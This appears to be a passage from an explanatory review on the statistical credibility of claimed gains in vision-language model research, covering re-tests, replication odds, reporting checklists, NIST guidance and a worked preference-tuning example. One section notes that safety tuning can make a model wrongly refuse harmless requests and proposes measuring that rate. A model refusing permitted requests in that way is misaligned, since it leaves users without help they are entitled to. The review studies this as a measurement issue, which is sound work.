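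Some gains partly held up. *Of Chains and Gains* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that learn to rate the quality of photographs. Reinforcement-trained models beat their base models even when both could produce many answers. But their advantage over averaging several ratings appeared mainly on images like those in training, and better ratings did not mean that the models relied more on their written reasoning.

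Differences in the amount or type of training data can also create a gain. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) compares its method with Vision-R1, which had been trained only on mathematics, so the researchers retrained Vision-R1 on their own 47,000 examples. The new method then led by 1.7 and 1.5 points in two comparisons, each averaged over seven benchmarks. On MMMU, it led by 0.1 and 0.4 points. Training data doesn't explain the remaining lead, but outside researchers have yet to confirm it.

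There is less evidence on preference tuning. According to *Same Semantics, Different Paths* (2026), the work that introduced mDPO, a tuning method for vision-language models, found that models that learn from preferred and rejected answers may ignore the image and rely on the text. This casts doubt on the usual explanation for the gains, but does not show whether the scores would reappear in another test. For multimodal safety tuning, there seems to be no independent re-test that compares an original gain with a repeated one.

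The table brings the clearest cases together. Re-tests seldom use the original paper's baseline, so most rows give the original claim in words.

| Method | Original gain or claim | When tested again | Likely reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastV | Over 70% of image tokens can go at tolerable loss | Keeps 89.8% of performance with 75% removed, against 95.0% for random selection (Wen and colleagues) | Keeps too much of the bottom of the image |
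| DivPrune | Varied tokens preserve more information | About 2 to 5 points above random pruning on InternVL3-8B (Peng and colleagues) | Held |
| Tip-Adapter-F | Beats a linear probe | 1.4 to 2.3 points below one (*CLIP's Visual Embedding Projector is a Few-shot Cornucopia*) | No more tuning on extra labels |
| TPT | Beats plain CLIP | +2.0 points on ten datasets (Sheng and colleagues) | Held with CLIP, nearly vanished with SigLIP |
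| Six successors to TPT | Improve on TPT | 0.4 to 2.0 points below it (Sheng and colleagues) | Same set-up for every method |
| Reinforcement learning for image quality | Reasoning improves ratings | Beats the base model, but beats averaging mainly on familiar images (Li, Zhu and colleagues) | Averaging accounts for part of the gain |
| Open-RS, text only | +10 to +15 points | +0.2 to +2.6 points on AIME 2024 (Hochlehnert and colleagues) | Few questions, varying runs and set-ups |
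| DeepScaleR, text only | Beats its starting model | +8.3 and +8.0 points on two years of AIME (Hochlehnert and colleagues) | Held |

The share of rows in which the gain held is not a replication rate, because researchers tend to re-test methods they already doubt, and surprising failures are easier to publish than confirmations.

### New images for an old test

Gains largely held up in the best-known test on new items. For years, researchers had tuned image classifiers against the same public test images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a new test set by following the original collection process as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models' ranking stayed largely the same, and improvements on the old images corresponded to slightly larger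 improvements on the new ones.

The fall in accuracy in this study shows that scores don't carry over unchanged to new images, but the gaps between models, which matter for comparing them, remained. Later papers sometimes cite the study for the opposite lesson. *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* refers to it when arguing that gains of a few percent on vision-language benchmarks more plausibly reflect overfitting than real progress.

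Sheng and colleagues ran a check closer to vision-language work, testing 13 versions of test-time adaptation methods on both the original ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, the re-created set. The average gain over plain CLIP was 2.1 points on both. Twelve of the 13 still beat CLIP on the new images, but the ranking of the methods was much less stable. BoostAdapter came first on the original images, 0.1 points ahead of the next method, and ninth on the new ones. The average gain of about two points over the baseline held up much better than the 0.1-point lead over another method.

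Whether a gain holds up also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Oh (2026), in *Position*, compared pairs of leading models on ten public leaderboards and set three conditions for the higher-ranked model. Its lead had to be more than negligible relative to the variation across tasks, it had to win more than 60% of the tasks, and it had to stay ahead after the fifth of tasks most favourable to it were removed. More than half of the pairs failed at least one condition. The last condition is severe, so failing it does not mean that an ordinary new selection of tasks would reverse the order.

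### What share of claimed gains is real?

Without a measured replication rate, one can still calculate what share of claims would be true under stated assumptions. Suppose 30% of new methods really improve the score. Each test has 50% power, and 2.5% of useless methods show a significant gain by chance. Out of 1,000 methods, 150 of the 300 good ones pass and so do about 18 of the 700 useless ones. The share of true claims is then

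0.30 × 0.50 / (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.025) = 90%

If each team makes ten independent tries and reports the best, a useless method has a 22% chance (1 − 0.975¹⁰) of at least one significant gain, so about 157 of the 700 useless methods pass. If the power stays at 50%, only 49% of claims are true. But if all ten versions of a good method contain the same real improvement, at least one will almost certainly pass, which raises the power to nearly 100% and the share of true claims to 66%.

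The starting assumption about how many methods work, the prior, makes a large difference:

| Methods that really work | One try, 50% power | Ten tries, 50% power | Ten tries, power near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 20% | 33% |
| 30% | 90% | 49% | 66% |
| 50% | 95% | 69% | 82% |

The ten-try columns somewhat understate the share of true claims when a team compares ten versions with one baseline on one benchmark. Those tests are correlated, so the chance of a false gain is about 14%, not 22%. With a 30% prior, 60% of claims would be true at 50% power and 75% at full power.

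Significant gains are more trustworthy on larger benchmarks because the test has more power. With 10% disagreement between the models, a true gain of two points has a 93% chance of being significant on one POPE split but only about 15% on MM-Vet. With one try and a 30% prior chance that the gain is real, 94% of significant gains would be true on POPE and 72% on MM-Vet. In another form of the winner's curse, the true gains that reach significance on MM-Vet would also look much too large, because measured gains below about four points can't be significant there.

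In this calculation, a claim counts as true if the method raises the score at all. The calculation does not account for faulty labels, an unfair baseline or leaked items.

### Why a result at p = 0.05 repeats only half the time

Suppose a measured gain just reaches p = 0.05, which puts it 1.96 standard errors above zero, and the true gain is exactly that large. A repeat on a new test set of the same size then has a 50% chance of being significant, because the new measured gain is as likely to fall below the significance threshold as above it.

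The chance is usually lower in practice, because published gains tend to overstate the true ones. If the true gain is half the reported one, a repeat of the same size will be significant only about 16% of the time. Stronger results repeat more reliably. If the reported gain is accurate, the chance is about 80% with p = 0.005 and about 91% with p = 0.001. Oh cites Berrar (2024), which also found that results with marginal p-values are unlikely to replicate.

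A single repeat that finds no significant gain is weak evidence against a marginal gain. Suppose a paper reports a gain of 2.0 points and a repeat finds 0.5, each with a standard error of one point. Only the first is significant, but the two results are compatible because the difference between them is 1.5 points, with a standard error of 1.4. Their average is 1.25 points, with a standard error of 0.7, but this will still be too high if the first result was selected for its size.

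A repeat with four times as many items is more informative because it halves the standard error. If the true gain equals a measured gain that only just reached p = 0.05, it would be significant in about 97% of such repeats. That falls to 50% if the true gain is half as large.

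## What should a paper report to make an alignment gain credible?

The evidence a paper should report depends on its claim. One training run and a paired interval can support a claim about a checkpoint. A claim about a training method also needs repeated runs, and a claim of better alignment needs controls that rule out simpler reasons for the higher score. Existing standards cover most of what a checkpoint claim needs, but little of what the other two need.

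### The NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, rejects any paper that leaves out its checklist. Authors answer 16 questions with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and briefly justify each answer. Question 7 asks whether the paper reports error bars or other information about statistical significance. To answer "yes", authors need to report error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for at least the experiments that support their main claims. They should also state which source of variation the error bars capture.

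Authors choose which source of variation to report. A team that trains one model and bootstraps the test questions can truthfully say it meets the requirement, then claim that its training method works, even though its error bars leave out variation between training runs. *Toward Cognitive Supersensing in Multimodal Large Language Model* would also meet the requirement, though it validated a training pipeline with two tests of fixed checkpoints.

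Question 6 asks how the authors chose their hyperparameters, but not whether the baseline got as much tuning. Question 8 asks whether the whole project, including failed experiments, used more computation than the reported experiments. A reader can learn from the answer that unreported runs exist, but not whether they were three pilot runs or sixty variants of the method. No question asks specifically for the answers to individual items, a primary benchmark fixed in advance, or a control that tests the paper's explanation.

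Authors may also answer "no", which is generally not grounds for rejection. The instructions give computational cost as an acceptable reason for missing error bars.

Some researchers think the checklist already requires too much. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, describes how the question grew from a single line in 2021 about error bars across random seeds into a longer set of rules from 2023. Recht calls the original line "not the worst question in the world", since it separates stable results from wildly variable ones, but sees the later additions as a threat to a successful way of doing research. Recht's re-creation of ImageNet partly supports this view, because most gains held up on the new images. But those comparisons used thousands of images, while MM-Vet has 218 items. The 2021 line suits a methods paper better than today's question in one respect, because its example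 of an error bar was variation across repeated runs.

### Compliance

Few papers report any statistics. Arawjo cites a count of over 400 benchmark papers, 16% of which did. Significance tests were slightly rarer in the medical-imaging survey by Christodoulou and colleagues. Claims of state-of-the-art performance are more common, and Oh found that the share of papers making them in their abstracts often exceeds 30% at major AI conferences.

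Oh also examined the Open VLM leaderboard, which ranks vision-language models by their average over many benchmarks. The top 20 models form 190 pairs, and in 42% of these the higher-ranked model failed at least one of Oh's three conditions. Most often, removing a few favourable benchmarks was enough to reverse the order.

Oh proposes replacing "state-of-the-art" with "ranks first on this benchmark" and reporting the share of benchmarks on which the model wins and the size of its lead. This requires no new experiments and would make many abstracts more accurate, but it can't show why a score rose. Visual contrastive decoding beat its sampled baseline in all 27 original comparisons, so it would have passed Oh's conditions on consistency and stability.

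There is little evidence on whether checklists change what authors do. Oh argues that awareness without enforcement changes nothing, and credits two reforms in medicine with improving practice, but gives no measurements. The reforms are CONSORT, a checklist for reporting clinical trials, and GRADE, which rates the quality of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. The NeurIPS checklist has included a question about error bars since 2021, yet SR found in 2025 that most vision-language papers give a single score per benchmark. This suggests that asking is not enough, though SR did not count NeurIPS papers separately, and more papers might have left out error bars without the checklist.

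Incentives may matter as much as reporting rules. NeurIPS (2026) now lists negative results among its types of contribution, which gives researchers somewhere to publish a re-test that fails to reproduce a gain.

### What the NIST documents add

Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) goes further into statistics. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on exactly the questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all questions similar to those in the test.

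Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different intervals. The usual standard error includes luck in the choice of questions, so it is right for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the document, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A paper should therefore report which accuracy its interval describes. For example, five repeats of greedy decoding on POPE would produce a tiny error bar, which a reader could easily mistake for the uncertainty about new images.

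Keller and colleagues also recommend generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each AI model. In the simplest version,

log-odds of a correct answer = ability of the model − difficulty of the question

A model with an ability of 2 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 1, and a 27% chance with a difficulty of 3. Keller and colleagues applied the approach to 22 language models on three text benchmarks. Their estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to ordinary averages, but had narrower intervals. The method also separates differences between questions from inconsistent answers to the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, but their results on individual questions were more consistent for tables than for logical fallacies.

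The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. The simple version above assumes that a question's difficulty is the same for every model, which would be wrong for visual contrastive decoding. That method made questions about present objects easier and questions about absent objects harder, and a single ability score would hide this. An analyst could fix this by giving each method a separate ability score for each kind of question.

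NIST's broader guide to benchmark testing, AI 800-2, is voluntary and seems to still be a draft. It covers how to choose benchmarks, run tests and report results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026, with comments open until the end of March. In July, *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, still linked to the first public draft. A newer NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), opened for comment in November but covers a different kind of evaluation.

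Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses the practices in the NIST draft. The draft lists two sources of variation, the random sampling of answers and the choice of test items. Both apply to a finished model, so the draft omits variation between training runs. It also recommends that evaluators consider publishing item-level results and that they qualify their claims.

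The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They ran 14 models more than 500 times in total, and argue that accuracy alone cannot show whether a model fails on the same tasks every time. Their proposal would help someone decide whether to deploy a model, but it too repeats only the evaluation, not the training.

The International Network, which brings together government bodies from ten members including the United States and the European Union, adds that evaluators who adjust a test as they go should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the result. Keeping such a log for both a new method and its baseline would show much of the search that NeurIPS's question about computation does not uncover. But the Network's document excludes the interpretation of results and the testing of refusals, so it is little help in judging a paper on safety tuning.

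### A graded standard

A workable standard is to require more evidence for stronger claims. Each row in the table adds to the requirements of the rows above it.

| Claim | What to report | Explanations this addresses |
|---|---|---|
| This checkpoint is better on questions of this kind | Both models' answers to every item; a paired interval; the exact prompt, image size, toolkit, grader and answer key | Luck in the choice of questions; different set-ups |
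| This method produces better models | Several training runs of both the method and the baseline; equal tuning; a primary outcome fixed beforehand; every variant tried; overlap between added training data and the test | A lucky run; selection of the best result; a weak baseline; leaked items |
| The method improves alignment | A sham control; blind baselines; yes rates or refusal rates; harmless requests refused; effects on general ability | A shift towards one answer; better guessing from text; a trade-off with other abilities |

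The most useful thing a paper can publish is a file for each model with one row per question, giving the item, the image, the model's full answer, the answer that the software extracted and the mark. It is also one of the easiest things to produce, and for a POPE split it has only 3,000 rows. With two such files, a reader can calculate the disagreement rate, group the questions by image, apply the corrected RePOPE labels, or give the answers to another grader, none of which is possible with just two averages.

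Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items, because simulations showed that they are often badly calibrated at that size. For the 76 spatial items of V\*Bench, an exact McNemar test is a safer choice. For MM-Vet, a team should also have people mark a sample of the answers to estimate how far the grader favours one model.

For a paper that proposes a method, five runs each of the method and the baseline are a reasonable target, with every score printed next to the average. The paper should also state how many settings the team tried for each and which data they used to choose among them. An appendix can list all the variants with their scores, including the abandoned ones, so that readers can judge how much selection took place.

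To show what caused a gain, a paper on preference tuning should report a sham control like those Yin and colleagues built for contrastive decoding. A team could keep the same pairs of answers but pick the preferred one in each pair by coin toss. The model would then train on the same images and texts for the same number of steps, but the preferences would carry no information. If its score rises as much as with the real preferences, people's judgments did not cause the gain. Training with blank images would similarly test whether the gain depends on the images.

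For safety tuning, the equivalent of the yes rate is how often the model refuses harmless requests. The paper has to report this rate, preferably for requests that resemble the harmful ones. A natural sham control is to prompt the untuned model to refuse when in doubt. If the prompted model has the same rates of right and wrong refusals as the tuned one, the tuning may only have made the model more cautious.

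A non-significant difference on a small test is weak evidence that a method does no harm, though papers often rely on it. Suppose tuning changes the outcome on 10% of 200 harmless requests, with as many new refusals as new answers. The measured change is zero, but the confidence interval runs from −4.4 to +4.4 points, so the tuning could have raised wrong refusals by four points. At the same 10% disagreement, an unchanged score on MMMU's 900 validation questions is consistent with a loss of two points. The paper should report these intervals and state how large a loss they rule out.

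### Preregistration when the test is public

A team preregisters a study by depositing its plan in a public archive that records the date before running the decisive test. For a methods paper, the plan would name the primary benchmark and metric, the baseline, the number of runs, the rule for discarding failed runs and the statistical test. The team can still explore other results, but readers can tell which analysis it planned in advance.

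Preregistration is weaker here than in medicine, where patients' outcomes do not exist yet when researchers register a clinical trial. Anyone can download POPE and score a model on it in minutes, so a team could see the result before registering. A preregistered plan is more convincing if the decisive data do not exist yet, for example because the team will train new runs with seeds listed in the plan or collect new images.

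An outside body can also run the test. In NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a programme with a July 2026 start date, volunteers submit models for testing on unseen data. The first three tasks use vision-language models to analyse images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST says the closed environment reduces the risk of contamination. A gain on POPE might not carry over to such specialised images, so its absence there would be weak evidence against a claim limited to everyday photographs.

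### One claim from start to finish

In an invented example, a team tunes LLaVA-1.5-7B on human preferences and reports gains of 1.2 points on POPE's adversarial split and 2.4 points on MM-Vet, based on one run each of the method and the baseline. The team claims in the paper's abstract that preference tuning improves visual alignment.

In the saved answers, the two models disagree on 180 of the 3,000 POPE questions, or 6%. Only the tuned model is right on 108 of these, and only the baseline on 72, which gives the tuned model a gain of 1.2 points. The standard error is 0.45 points, z is 2.7, and the interval runs from 0.3 to 2.1 points, so the gain is unlikely to come from chance in the choice of questions. This result could be weaker if the differences between the models are correlated across questions about the same image. With a correlation of 0.2 within each image, z would fall to 1.9.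 The team should therefore compute the interval by resampling images.

SR's five runs of LLaVA-1.5 had a standard deviation of 0.37 on this split. Adding this variation between runs for both the method and the baseline raises the standard error to 0.69 and lowers z to about 1.7 (p = 0.08), so the gain is no longer significant.

This calculation may understate z, because some of the variation between runs may already be counted in the 6% disagreement. The 0.37 also comes from training the whole model, while preference tuning starts from a finished checkpoint and may vary less. If every run starts from the same checkpoint, only the tuned model varies, and z is about 2.1 even with SR's figure, but the claim then covers only that checkpoint. The true z depends on the run variance, which the team has not measured.

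On MM-Vet, a gain of 2.4 points equals about five questions. This is less than the 3.0 points needed to exceed run variance alone, and less than the 4.2 points needed to exceed item-sampling error at 10% disagreement. With both errors included, z is 0.9.

Two gains in the same direction may be stronger evidence than one, but even if these results were independent, adding their z values and dividing by √2 would give 1.9, just short of significance. They are not fully independent as evidence about the method, because the same training run produced both.

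**Alignment.** Nothing so far shows that the model uses the image better. Suppose the saved answers break down as follows:

| Change on the adversarial split | Present objects | Absent objects |
|---|---|---|
| From yes to no | 64 (now wrong) | 98 (now right) |
| From no to yes | 10 (now right) | 8 (now wrong) |

The reported gain of 1.2 points is a net 36 more correct answers. But the model now answers yes to 144 fewer questions, a drop of 4.8 points in its yes rate. The random split contains the same questions about present objects, so under greedy decoding the tuned model loses 54 correct answers there. In the tests by Yin and colleagues, the untuned model wrongly answered yes for only 32 absent objects on that split, so even if tuning corrected all 32, accuracy on it would fall by 0.7 points. The abstract's claim of better alignment would depend on which split the team chose to report.

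This evidence would support the following sentence: "In one training run, preference tuning raised accuracy on POPE's adversarial split by 1.2 points (paired 95% interval 0.3 to 2.1) and lowered the yes rate by 4.8 points; we have not tested whether other runs give the same result." The change in MM-Vet score can stay in the table, with an interval of about −1.8 to 6.6 to show the uncertainty from the choice of questions, but it supports no claim.

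More runs on the same 3,000 questions would reduce the error from variation between runs, but not the error from using a limited sample of questions. The versions of POPE for two other image collections provide another 6,000 adversarial questions. The table compares three designs, using SR's run variance and adding both errors in full.

| Runs of each method | Questions | Smallest significant gain | Chance of detecting a true gain of 1.2 | Chance of detecting a true gain of 0.6 |
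|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 1.3 points | 41% | 14% |
| 5 | 3,000 | 1.0 points | 66% | 22% |
| 5 | 9,000 | 0.7 points | 93% | 41% |

The last column matters because published gains tend to overstate the true ones. If the true gain is half the reported one, even the largest of these designs will probably miss it.

A good follow-up would include five runs with the real preferences and five with the coin-toss preferences, all tested on the 9,000 questions. The team would register accuracy as the primary outcome and report the yes rate and the other splits alongside it. If the runs with real preferences score more than 0.7 points higher at a similar yes rate, the team can say that the preferences themselves improved the answers. If both versions beat the untuned model by the same amount, the gain probably came from the extra training. No number of reruns would be enough for MM-Vet, because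 detecting a true gain of 2.4 points with 80% power takes about 1,350 items at 10% disagreement. The team would need a longer test of the same skills.

### When retraining is unaffordable or the model is closed

Many teams can't afford ten training runs. That is a good reason to do fewer, but it doesn't make a single run stronger evidence. A team with one run can still make a well-supported claim about its checkpoint.

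A team can also get more from a fixed budget by repeating only the last stage of training, as SR did with InternVL2.5, provided it reports that the earlier stages did not vary. Instead of running eight ablations once each, it could run the two most important ones four times each with the same training compute. Testing on more questions reduces item-sampling error and usually takes much less compute than training. The team can also borrow a published run variance, though the worked example shows how much the answer depends on whether that figure applies to its own setup. Measuring the variance on a smaller model is risky too, since SR's figures for MM-Vet differed widely between model sizes.

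Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, note that solving a single task in some agent benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars. They propose hierarchical Bayesian models, which pull uncertain results on small tests towards the average of related tests. Suppose a method gains 2 points on average over a group of tests, and its true gains on individual tests typically lie within 2 points of that average. One small test shows a gain of 10 points with a standard error of 5. The model gives this result a weight of 2² / (2² + 5²), or 14%, which shrinks the estimated gain from 10 points to about 3.

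Such a model makes good use of scarce data, but the estimate depends on the tests being related. In their flowchart for choosing a method, Luettgau and colleagues state that a model with deterministic output needs no statistics. That is true for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy.

With a closed model, outsiders can't repeat the training or search the training data, and the provider may withdraw the version they tested. They can still record the exact version and date, run the baseline and the new method during the same period, ask each question several times and save every answer. Others can then check the scoring after the model is gone, but they can't check whether the model would give the same answers again. These records are enough to support a claim about a prompt or a decoding method on that version. A claim that the method works in general needs results from several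 models, preferably including an open one.

### Small gains that add up

A strict standard could discourage useful work, because many good ideas raise scores by only half a point. Ten real gains of that size would add up to five points if they did not overlap, but each is hard to confirm separately. At 10% disagreement, detecting a half-point gain with 80% power takes about 31,000 questions, a hundred times as many as detecting a five-point gain.

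Small changes are much easier to test together than separately. Researchers can train a model with all the promising changes and compare it with the original baseline over several runs. This shows whether the changes work together, but not which of them mattered. It also guards against mistaking a series of lucky results for progress, since ten published half-point gains, each over a different baseline, may add up to five points or to almost nothing. A paper can report its half-point gain with an uncertainty interval, even one that includes zero, and present the change as a candidate for such a test.

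Small gains can also matter a great deal when accuracy is already high. Going from 98% to 99% halves the errors, which may be important for a model that describes medicine labels to blind users. Such a gain is easier to detect, because two models with so few errors can't disagree often. If they disagree on 2% of items, about 1,600 questions are enough for 80% power. Errors in the answer key then become the main obstacle. With 5.5% of its labels wrong, POPE could not reliably separate models that are right 98% and 99% of the time, however many runs the team made.
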